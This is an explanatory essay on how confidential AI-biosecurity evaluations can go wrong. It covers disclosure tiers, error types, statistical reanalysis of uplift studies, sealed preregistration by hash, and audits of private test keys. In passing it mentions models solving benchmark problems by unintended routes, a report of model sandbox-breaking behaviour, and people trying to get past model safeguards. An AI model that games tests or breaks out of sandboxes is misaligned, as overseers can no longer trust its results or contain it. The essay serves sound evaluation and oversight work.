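# Designing error correction into confidential AI-biosecurity evaluations

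## What AI-biosecurity evaluations withhold, and how they can be wrong

AI-biosecurity evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Developers run them on their own models, mostly before release, and government institutes and specialist firms run others. The results inform decisions about which safeguards a model needs and who may use it. Evaluators seldom publish everything, because the questions, reference answers and model outputs often contain information that might help someone make or use such a weapon. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. An evaluation is confidential if the evaluators keep all or part of its questions, methods, data or results from the public.

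Withholding material makes mistakes harder to catch. Open research relies on strangers to rerun the code or notice that a question has two right answers. Few strangers can see a confidential evaluation, and the people who can are often colleagues of whoever made the mistake.

### The main kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, sorts evaluation methods into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, so evaluators can repeat it on each new model. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting specialized laboratory work. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) report that the leading model scored 43.8% on this test, while virologists answering questions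 in their own specialties scored 22.1%.

In red-teaming, experts act as attackers. They question the model, adapt to its replies, and look for harmful abilities and ways past the safeguards. They don't work from a fixed list of questions, so the findings depend heavily on who the experts are and what they consider dangerous.

Agentic tasks give the model tools and a multi-step job, such as writing code, running it and acting on the output. The Frontier Model Forum classes them as benchmarks, though their results depend heavily on the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan and call tools. In ABC-Bench, a set of such tasks, Chan and colleagues describe how scripts from one OpenAI model directed a liquid-handling robot to assemble DNA with the expected sequences. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with specialized biological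 software may have abilities that neither shows alone, so testing them separately may miss those abilities.

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes an early one by the research organization RAND, in which 45 participants worked in teams. The researchers randomly chose which teams could use a language model as well as the internet. Graders scored the teams' plans and found no significant difference between the two groups. Of the four kinds of test, uplift studies come closest to answering the practical question, but each result holds only for the participants, tasks and model tested.

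These tests are easy to overinterpret. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the founding document of a group of evaluators that the nonprofit helps convene, states that none of them directly measures biological risk. A low score helps rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to it and the evaluators got the model to do its best. A test of safeguards shows whether the controls held in the configuration tested, but not whether the underlying model has the ability.

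### The decisions that rest on the tests

Many developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. The *System Card* (2026) released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon. It has CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that its new model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In June it had already called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

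The verdict affects who can use the model for biology research. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic reserves the more permissive Mythos for vetted users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Fable version released that November blocks most biology research tasks and passes the request to an older model. Organizations that want more access can apply through a verification program.

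The definition of a threshold can change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company policies, records that CB-2 once concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" but now requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a reader could reasonably see the new wording as harder to meet. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the Mythos 5 generation, notes that Anthropic took protective measures in response to both CB-1 and CB-2 while judging that the model met only CB-1. Evidence that a model is near a threshold therefore matters even when the official verdict stays the same.

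### What the Frontier Model Forum would publish

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out developers' shared view of what the public should see. Tier 1 information is for everyone. Tier 2 is for trusted networks: government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators. Tier 3 is for those responsible for guarding against the risk, chiefly the developer and, where appropriate, government agencies. An asterisk marks items whose tier may change depending on the evaluation results.

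| Tier | Item | What the Forum recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research question | A clear statement, as long as it gives away nothing hazardous about the threat |
| 1 | Scientific domain | The broad field, with any sub-field named only at a high level |
| 1 | High-level methods | The type of test and its general content; for benchmarks, one sample question without hazardous details |
| 1 | Public-benchmark methods | Full disclosure |
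| 1 | Participant profile | Participants' expertise in biology and experience with the AI |
| 1 | Models tested* | Names, unless the results would help someone exploit an unreleased model |
| 1 | Task examples* | Harmless examples only |
| 1 | Analysis methodology* | Enough for readers to assess the numbers critically, without details of misuse-relevant abilities |
| 1 | Key high-level findings* | Accuracy, human baseline, and general risk level before and after safeguards |
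| 1 | Public-benchmark results | Full disclosure |
| 1 | Study limitations | Statistical power, bias, and how far the results generalize |
| 2 | Fully specified threat models* | Trusted contacts only, and mostly private for the gravest threats |
| 2 | In-depth methods | Detailed research design, including sensitive or proprietary materials |
| 2 | Detailed analysis and interpretation* | The reasoning from test results to risk, with perhaps a high-level public summary |
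| 2 | Model enhancements* | Scaffolding, fine-tuning and other means of raising performance |
| 3 | Specific model vulnerabilities* | Only those who need them for a decision, until a fix or a preset date |
| 3 | Training data | No details of the data that improved a model on a biology benchmark |
| 3 | Private datasets | Developers, evaluators and national-security bodies that need them |

A reader with access only to Tier 1 would know what the evaluators asked, roughly how they tested it, and what they concluded. To find a mistake, the reader would also want the questions and answer key, the exact procedure, the model's setup, and the reasoning that leads from scores to a risk level. For any test that is not already public, most of that is in Tiers 2 and 3. The Forum says that the detailed methods of uplift studies, in particular, should stay within trusted networks or remain private.

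The Forum's reasons for withholding information deserve to be taken seriously. Besides the information hazard, it considers an attention hazard, meaning that an account of how someone might misuse AI can give a reader the idea. The Forum therefore makes caution the default and widens circulation only with high confidence that no such hazard will follow. Commercial secrecy is another reason, since some tests and training data are proprietary. The safety argument is strongest for a working list of a model's weaknesses. It looks much weaker for, say, the code that averages the scores, which need not contain any biology. The Forum's own experts disagreed about whether to disclose model enhancements publicly, though many wanted to. Without a consensus, the Forum suggests that evaluators might at least publish something general, such as the hours they spent improving the model's performance.

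According to the brief, some experts would depart from the default and share more in every category when a developer makes an "inability safety claim", a claim that its model lacks a certain ability. Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is one such claim. If the evaluators have really shown that the ability is absent, the material should be less dangerous to share, and outsiders need it to assess the claim. But the argument about danger depends on the finding being correct, which is what the outsiders are supposed to check. Where a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond an overall risk level, so the public would get the least evidence for the most alarming conclusions.

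Belonging to a trusted network does not guarantee access to the evidence either. NTI brings evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States into one working group, but its rules forbid them to exchange non-public questions, data or results. The restriction is understandable in a group that spans rival states, and members can still compare published methods.

### Six ways to be wrong

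An *item error* is a test question that is flawed or has a wrong answer in its key. Suppose a school quiz asks at what temperature water boils in Denver, and the key gives 100 °C. A model that answers 95 °C is right, because water boils at a lower temperature at Denver's altitude, but it is marked wrong. To spot the error, someone has to read the question and know the subject, and few people who know the subject can see a private dataset.

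An *elicitation error* occurs when a test understates a model's ability because the evaluators prompted it poorly or gave it inadequate tools or resources. For example, NTI notes that running a model at "high" reasoning effort when "max" was available can change its score, and reports do not always state the setting. A possible case in a real assessment comes from *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of Anthropic's public evidence. On one automated sequence-modeling task, people had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the small units of text a model processes). The review estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. It did not show that more resources would have raised the model's score, and it agreed with Anthropic that the model probably falls short of CB-2.

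An evaluation can also be wrong because of a *scoring error*, a mistake by a human or automated grader in marking an answer. Anthropic corrected its Opus 4.6 model's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57%. A better checking process had flagged 11 problems that the model solved by unintended routes, and when Anthropic closed those routes and reran the problems, 8 answers were still correct. Descriptions of the marking can be wrong too. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew an account of a grading change on a different benchmark because the published runs had not yet used the change. Both tests are harmless and have answers that someone can check, whereas expert red-teaming has no answer key. The same review points out that the CB-2 judgment relies on subjective assessments from possibly fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons.

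An *analysis error* is a mistake in the code, data handling or statistics that turn scores into a result. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, found one in an Anthropic risk report on a subject unrelated to biology. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models and, in its summary, counted one missing response as negative. Catching such an error generally requires seeing the individual answers.

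An *inference error* is an unjustified conclusion about real-world risk drawn from a correct result. For example, Chan and colleagues caution that benchmark scores such as those on the virology test do not establish that a model can take an experiment from start to finish. According to NTI, justifying a conclusion about risk requires a threat model that names the actor, the setting and the path to harm, plus evidence that the measured ability would ease a bottleneck on that path or make the harm worse. Inference errors can also understate risk. A trial too small to detect a worrying effect may find "no significant difference", and a hurried reader may take this to mean that the model gives no help.

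*Selective reporting* means choosing which results, outcomes or analyses to report after seeing them. Suppose a study measures 20 independent outcomes to test whether tea helps people solve crosswords, and tea has no effect. At the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the paper reports only that outcome, tea will seem to work even though every number in the paper is accurate. Readers therefore need a list of everything the researchers measured, but reports can omit even basic figures. Peppin and colleagues found that Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" for its Claude 3 model without giving the sample size, the participants' expertise or clear information on statistical significance. These omissions don't prove that Anthropic reported selectively, but they leave readers unable to rule it out.

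### False reassurance and false alarm

Of these errors, poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and a wrong answer key usually does the same to a model that knows the subject. The others can produce false reassurance, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, or false alarm, where they report one the model lacks.

The losses from the two kinds of error differ enough to change what a sensible developer should do. Let *R* be the expected loss from leaving a dangerous model without strong safeguards, *A* the loss from restricting a harmless one, and *p* the probability that the model is dangerous. Assuming the safeguards work, they are worth having when *pR* exceeds (1 − *p*)*A*, or when *p* exceeds *A*/(*A* + *R*). If *R* is 99 times *A*, the threshold is 1%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but a release that contributes to an epidemic is hard to reverse, and some people do try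 to misuse these systems. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. With a 1% threshold, an error as small as one that shifts the estimate of *p* from 2% to 0.5% reverses the decision.

A false alarm does less harm per case than a missed danger, but the harm is still significant. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. Those mistakes came from filters rather than evaluators, but a filter introduced because of a mistaken evaluation would obstruct legitimate scientists in much the same way. Peppin and colleagues worried more broadly that policy attention and money were going to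 threat models with little evidence behind them. Their assessment of the models of 2023 and 2024 is dated, now that Anthropic treats its own models as having CB-1 capabilities, but their criticism of thinly reported studies holds up better.

Secrecy can let either mistake persist. A biologist whose request the filter blocks can complain, but she cannot show that the evaluation behind the filter was wrong. A year without an attack does not show it either, because effective safeguards would produce the same result as a harmless model. False reassurance produces no complaints, because users get their answers, and the first outside sign of trouble might be an attempted attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it. The gap was a failure of protection, not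 of evaluation, but it shows that a fault can last when no outsider is able to notice it.

### Error detection and legitimacy

Error detection is a check's ability to find a mistake that exists. Legitimacy is acceptance of a finding by people who cannot inspect it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum gives both as reasons for openness, citing replication by other researchers and public trust, but it is easy to get one without the other. A famous scientist who endorses a summary may win over the public without having had any chance of finding a wrong answer key, while an unknown contractor who marks every answer again may find several and persuade nobody. Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of containing a serious error, and a check would catch 80% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. If the check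 could not have caught the error, the chance is still 20%, even if a distinguished scientist did the checking.

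## Preregistered analysis: two studies of whether AI helps people do biology

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, outcomes and analyses before anyone sees the data. It mainly guards against selective reporting, because researchers who must name their main outcome in advance can't measure twenty and pick the best-looking one afterwards. It can also settle arguments about statistics, because whether some methods are correct depends on what the researchers planned. OpenAI's report on an early biosecurity uplift study mentions no registered plan, and a critic drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

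### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists, who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students, who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave 25 people in each group access to the internet alone and the other 25 access to the internet and its GPT-4 model. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. One of its experts marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and then a second expert and an automated grader checked the marks.

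With GPT-4, mean accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Mean completeness was also higher, by 0.82 and 0.41 points respectively. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". A news article, *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024), called the result "good news, sort of".

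Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. The accuracy result missed this threshold because OpenAI corrected for running many tests. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the result would have been significant if the company had assessed only total accuracy.

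### How a correction can decide the verdict

In the crossword example, 20 tests of a useless treatment gave a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With 50 independent tests, the chance is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests then needs a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant, and the chance of any false positive falls to about 5%.

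OpenAI compared the groups on five outcomes (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty) on each of five tasks, for both experts and students. That makes 50 comparisons, but the report does not state what number OpenAI divided its significance threshold by.

The choice of number matters a great deal. Suppose that individual experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a figure invented for this example. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the experts' 0.88-point gain is 1.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.42 points. A one-sided t-test, which tests only for improvement, then gives a p-value of about 0.02.

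| Tests counted | Threshold for each | Smallest significant gain | Is 0.88 significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (experts' total accuracy) | 0.05 | 0.71 points | Yes |
| 2 (total accuracy, experts and students) | 0.025 | 0.85 points | Yes |
| 10 (accuracy on each task, experts and students) | 0.005 | 1.14 points | No |
| 50 (all outcomes and tasks, experts and students) | 0.001 | 1.39 points | No |

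The experts' scores are the same in every row. The table makes the stricter approaches look better than they are, because it applies each threshold to the average over five tasks. Scores on a single task vary more from person to person, so a real effect is harder to detect when researchers test the tasks one at a time.

The correction makes false alarms rarer and missed effects more common. If GPT-4 really added 0.88 points, the single test in this example would detect the gain about 65% of the time, and the test at 0.001 only about 13% of the time. That makes the correction a bad choice if missing a dangerous model does much more harm than restricting a harmless one. OpenAI made much the same point in its discussion, saying that common statistical methods aim to limit false positives, although a false negative may be far worse in tests of model risk.

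### Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI had misanalyzed its data, probably by accident, in a way that underreported the risk. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction is for fishing expeditions, in which a researcher tries many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and reports whichever one works. In his view, the obvious hypothesis from the start was that access to a language model makes people more accurate. A single test of that hypothesis needs no correction, and according to OpenAI's own footnote, it would have been significant. He added that groups of 25 were very small, and that failing to find a significant effect does not show that there is none.

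I think this is mostly right. Correcting for all 50 comparisons gives participants' ratings of task difficulty the same weight as the accuracy of their answers. Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as they probably are here, since someone who writes an accurate answer will probably write a fairly complete one.

But the choice of a single test is less obvious than Marcus suggests. OpenAI could reasonably have tested accuracy or completeness, among experts, students or everyone together. The footnote doesn't specify which group's total accuracy it means. Anyone who picks total accuracy after seeing the charts is also choosing an analysis after the fact. A dated plan naming the main test would have ended the argument, and Marcus asked for a larger study of experts with "a single preregistered test".

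Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that on each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 chance. The comparison fails because the same people did all five tasks, so a few stronger biologists in the GPT-4 group could have raised the count on every task. He also highlighted one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against 1 of 25 without it. A one-sided exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17, and he picked that task out of five because it looked striking, which is the kind of selection the Bonferroni correction was designed to restrain.

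Marcus also complained that OpenAI had reported neither its statistical test nor the p-value. OpenAI did name the test, a one-sided t-test, in the report's appendix, and said that a second method led to the same conclusion, but the footnote on total accuracy has no p-value. OpenAI's page contains no reply to Marcus, though OpenAI concedes in the footnote his main point about the arithmetic.

Matthew Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the correction as the core of the public criticism and asked whether there was more to consider than statistical significance. The practical effect also matters, because a significant gain of 0.88 points might make no difference to an attacker, while a gain too small for this study to detect might help. OpenAI tried to address this by counting people who scored at least 8, but it admitted that nobody knew what level of help would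 be dangerous.

Marcus could recalculate OpenAI's result only because the company had published the group sizes, the average gains and the footnote, none of which contained any biology. OpenAI withheld the full task list and the marking scheme as information hazards, so the public argument was about the correction and not the quality of the tasks.

### A trial with a public plan

Active Site, a research nonprofit, later preregistered and ran a much longer trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to attempt five practical tasks that used low-risk materials to model parts of making a virus. The trial assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus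 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

The primary outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The one-sided p-value was 0.759, so the trial found no significant benefit from AI.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted, a website for preregistering studies, before the participants started. They registered a detailed statistical plan there after the trial had begun but before unblinding, when analysts learn who was in which group. Until then, only two coordinators who carried samples knew the groups, and they had no part in the design, marking or analysis. The registration, statistical plan and analysis code are all public.

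For the random assignment, an independent statistician used numbers from the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government service that publishes new random numbers at set times. The researchers had registered in advance which times they would use, so redrawing the groups until they looked favorable would have left evidence.

Some details did change:

| What changed | When | Reason the researchers gave |
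|---|---|---|
| An easier standard for moving on from the warm-up task | Day 2 | Few people passed at first |
| DNA yield required in one core task, cut to a fifth | Before the first sample | The laboratory kit's capacity |
| Output required in another core task, cut to a fifth | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received only small volumes of material |
| Fisher's exact test in place of a z-test | Before unblinding | Too few successes for the z-test |

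The third change altered the definition of success for the main outcome after everyone had finished. That would look bad in a trial without blinding, but here the analysts did not know which group an easier standard would favor. Readers can easily check the change of test from the published counts. The original z-test gives a p-value of about 0.64, compared with 0.76 for the test that replaced it, and neither is close to significance.

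The plan also helps readers judge how well the evidence supports each later claim. Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that AI access "did improve" performance on the cell-culture task. In the planned main analysis, which included everyone, the success rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). The difference is significant (p = 0.025) only in a supporting analysis of the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, and leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that randomization created. The researchers had also decided not to correct for testing several individual tasks. A Bonferroni correction for the four they had named as secondary outcomes would require a p-value below 0.0125. The improvement may well be real, but "did improve" is too strong for this evidence.

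### What nine successes can exclude

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. The success rate in the AI group was 0.79 times the rate in the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. (Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of studies.) The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that one or two lucky participants could have changed this ratio substantially. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18.

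Given five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a success rate of 17%, or 2.6 times the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI, at which about 75 people per group would have been enough. The experts and practiced forecasters they surveyed were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%.

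The trial did rule out a gain as large as the 21.6 percentage points in its plan. The confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. This result applies to novices working alone for eight weeks with the models of mid-2025. It provides little evidence about experts, or about novices with more time.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks combined, the estimated ratio is 1.32, even though fewer people in the AI group completed them, because the model also uses data from the other tasks. The researchers chose this approach after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it was not the preregistered test, and they clearly label it post hoc.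 It is a sensible way to use sparse data, and three alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

A summary can easily drop the "post hoc" label. Active Site reports the 5% and 7% completion rates and then a "best estimate" that the effect lies between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the post-hoc model for the core tasks. The planned comparison gave a wider interval, 0.24 to 2.62.

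A study published in the same month shows that the benefit of AI depends heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices using AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based tasks. The two studies' findings are compatible, since someone can find the right answer on a computer and still fail to carry out the work in a lab. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the studies as the most rigorous attempts yet to base this kind of risk assessment on empirical evidence.

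### Registering a plan in secret

Hong and colleagues could publish their plans because the tasks used low-risk materials, and an advisory board had considered the ethical risks of publication. The plan for a confidential evaluation may have to name hazardous tasks or describe a route to harm. Evaluators can still commit to such a plan in advance by giving a sealed copy to someone else or publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it.

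Economists already file private analysis plans in the AEA RCT Registry, the American Economic Association's public list of randomized trials. The change log for one trial shows that its plan went from private to public in the same update that marked the trial as completed. An AI evaluator could use a similar registry and open the plan only to an approved reviewer.

The fingerprint method uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find a second file that gives the same one. It works like this:

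1. The evaluators write the plan *m* and generate a long random string *r*.
2. They compute *c* = *H*(*r*, *m*), where *H* is the hash function, and publish *c* under the study's name in a place where they cannot backdate it.
3. They run the study.
4. They give *r* and *m* to a reviewer, who repeats the calculation. If the answer is *c*, the plan is the one they committed to.

The random string prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the plan. Without it, someone who suspected that a short plan said either "accuracy" or "completeness" could hash both versions and see which one matched.

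Someone who holds a deposited copy of the plan can produce it even if the evaluators lose it or don't want to disclose it, but might also leak it. Publishing a hash reveals almost nothing about the plan, but the evaluators can later refuse to release the plan itself. They could also publish hashes of ten different plans and later reveal whichever suited the results, so a reviewer must ask for every commitment made under the study's name. If the evaluators hash the statistical plan separately from the hazardous tasks, they can later publish the statistical plan without revealing the tasks. They can use the same method to fix an answer key in advance.

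Two change logs on the AEA RCT Registry illustrate what a reviewer might look for. In the first, a plan became public in December 2025, with the hashes of a file called "Pre-Analysis plan December 2025", although the registration dates from January 2024 or earlier. A reviewer would want to know when the registry first received the file, since the filename doesn't prove that the researchers wrote their plan late. In the second, researchers replaced a plan with a version titled "clean (no track changes, sorry for that)" 27 minutes after the previous update, presumably for innocent reasons. The log kept the old file's name and hashes, so anyone who later obtains a copy of that file can confirm that it is the version the researchers replaced.

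Those logs use MD5 and SHA-1, older hash functions for which cryptographers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. A dishonest team could therefore prepare two plans with the same hash in advance. A new system for AI evaluations should use a stronger function such as SHA-256.

Readers also need to know that a plan exists. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a proposed reporting format, includes preregistration in its general framework but leaves the record itself to separate registration systems. A card for a confidential evaluation would therefore need to link to the sealed entry.

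### What a reviewer learns from the plan

Suppose OpenAI had sealed a plan that named the experts' total accuracy as its only main test, with a threshold of 5%. A reviewer who opened it could work through the report as follows:

1. List every outcome in the plan and tick off the ones in the report. Anything left over is an unreported outcome.
2. Compare the main test and its threshold. Here the reviewer would find that OpenAI had planned one test and then applied a correction for many.
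3. Compare the date of each change with the date of unblinding. A change made while the analysts were blind is much less worrying than one made afterwards.
4. Run the planned analysis on the original scores. This can also expose an analysis error, but only if the reviewer has the data.

Now suppose the sealed plan had called for a Bonferroni correction across all 50 comparisons. The report would match the plan and the reviewer would find no deviation, but the study would still have had little chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues had the same kind of problem when they registered success rates that proved far too high. Sealing a plan until the end of a study rules out advice that might catch such problems before the study starts. A reader who understands statistics can object to the choice of test, and one who has run similar trials might question the expected success rates.

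A flawed task also passes a hash check, because the hash matches whether the answer key is right or wrong. Poor elicitation passes too. In the GPT-4 study, the experts used a special version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version. OpenAI found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and noticed students spending time trying to get around the model's safeguards. The safeguards may therefore partly explain why the students' gain was small. Preregistering this design would not have improved it.

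Dating a plan also leaves a loophole, because a hash proves that the plan existed by a certain day but not that it was written before the evaluators saw any results. Nobody can secretly put 153 people through eight weeks of laboratory work and then register the trial as new. But an automated benchmark may take only hours, so a developer could run it privately, see the score, and then write a plan that fits. For benchmarks, registration is convincing only if someone else controls access to the questions or the model until the plan is filed.

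A preregistered result can also be out of date. The GPT-4 that OpenAI gave the students matched a version from June 2023, seven months before the report appeared. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and the paper came out six months after the final session. Active Site calls its result a "snapshot" and recommends repeating such studies regularly. Anthropic has since judged that its Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. The registered trial cannot confirm or refute that judgment, because none of its participants used the model.

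## Independent checking of private test questions

Preregistration doesn't fix errors in the test questions. Experts have to work through the questions to find those errors, and in a confidential evaluation the evaluator chooses the experts. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a useful case because its makers checked their questions with some care and one of them, the biosecurity organization SecureBio, still runs it on unreleased models.

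### How SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organization recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience. Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Most questions describe an experiment and ask what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with neither author nor reviewer knowing the other's identity. SecureBio then dropped the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322, of which 221 include an image.

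For a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas they had named as their own expertise. The virologists had not written or reviewed these questions, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people who worked on the test. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a forum announcement of the results, reports that they could also use the internet. They averaged 22.1%, the figure Chan and colleagues cite. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when the test came out in April 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they were given.

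SecureBio left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous to include. Its general rules for private tests restrict access to the rest. SecureBio runs these tests for developers, withholds the solutions and scoring information, and reports only summary figures, so that nobody can train a model to answer particular questions. These precautions are sensible, but they also mean that a developer surprised by a score cannot check the disputed questions to see whether its model was right.

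### What the makers' own review leaves open

A score of 22.1% is low for specialists working in their own field. The answer format may be part of the reason. SecureBio's knowledge tests take either open answers or "multiple-response" answers, where the test-taker must select every correct option. Suppose a question has five options and a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If her judgments are independent, she gets the whole question right only 0.74⁵ of the time, or about 22%, so her score understates what she knows. But an answer key with many mistakes would also produce low scores, and the scores alone don't distinguish the two explanations.

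SecureBio thinks each key records the consensus of a few virologists, and that individual experts identify this consensus less well than SecureBio had expected, while leading models identify it surprisingly well. That is plausible, but a few people can agree on a wrong answer, and SecureBio mentions "a few consistent cases" in which models disagreed with the key. The models may have been wrong in all of them, but someone has to check these cases, preferably someone who didn't write or approve the key.

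The test makers' own reviewers can catch ambiguous wording and careless mistakes. But a reviewer who sees the proposed answer first tends to ask whether it is defensible, which is an easier test to pass than whether she would have reached it herself. She also follows the makers' instructions and schedule. An outsider who answers the question before seeing the proposed answer avoids both problems.

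The virologists who set the human baseline nearly provided an independent check by accident, because they answered questions they had never seen. If most of them had given the same answer to a question and it differed from the key, that would have been good evidence of an error in the question or its key. But SecureBio was measuring the virologists, so it counted each disagreement against the human score and left the key unchanged.

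### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which also worked on the VCT. Its questions and answers are public, so outsiders could check them. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed odd answers while testing its own agent and began an audit. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, FutureHouse used its agent and independent experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

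The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes FutureHouse's more exact estimate of 29%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.7 percentage points. The interval is a little puzzling, because the usual formula for a random sample of 321 gives ±5.0 points, while checking every question in a set of 321 would leave no sampling error for that set. Neither calculation includes the larger uncertainty about how to classify the fifth of questions whose answers could be judged right or wrong. FutureHouse also had an interest in the outcome, since every wrong key made its agent look better, but it cited the conflicting papers so readers could judge for themselves.

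The official answer to a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the subject don't count it as terrestrial matter. FutureHouse also could not find a good source for another official answer, that adult snakeflies feed on nectar.

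FutureHouse blamed the organizers' method of selecting questions. Question writers had to show that leading models got a question wrong, but reviewers didn't have to verify the full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. This kind of filter concentrates errors. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and the models get 80% of the sound questions right but match a wrong key only 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions and about 48 flawed ones survive, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 20% without any dishonesty. The VCT's web-search filter probably has a weaker effect of the same kind, because people searching the web rarely arrive at the answer in a wrong key.

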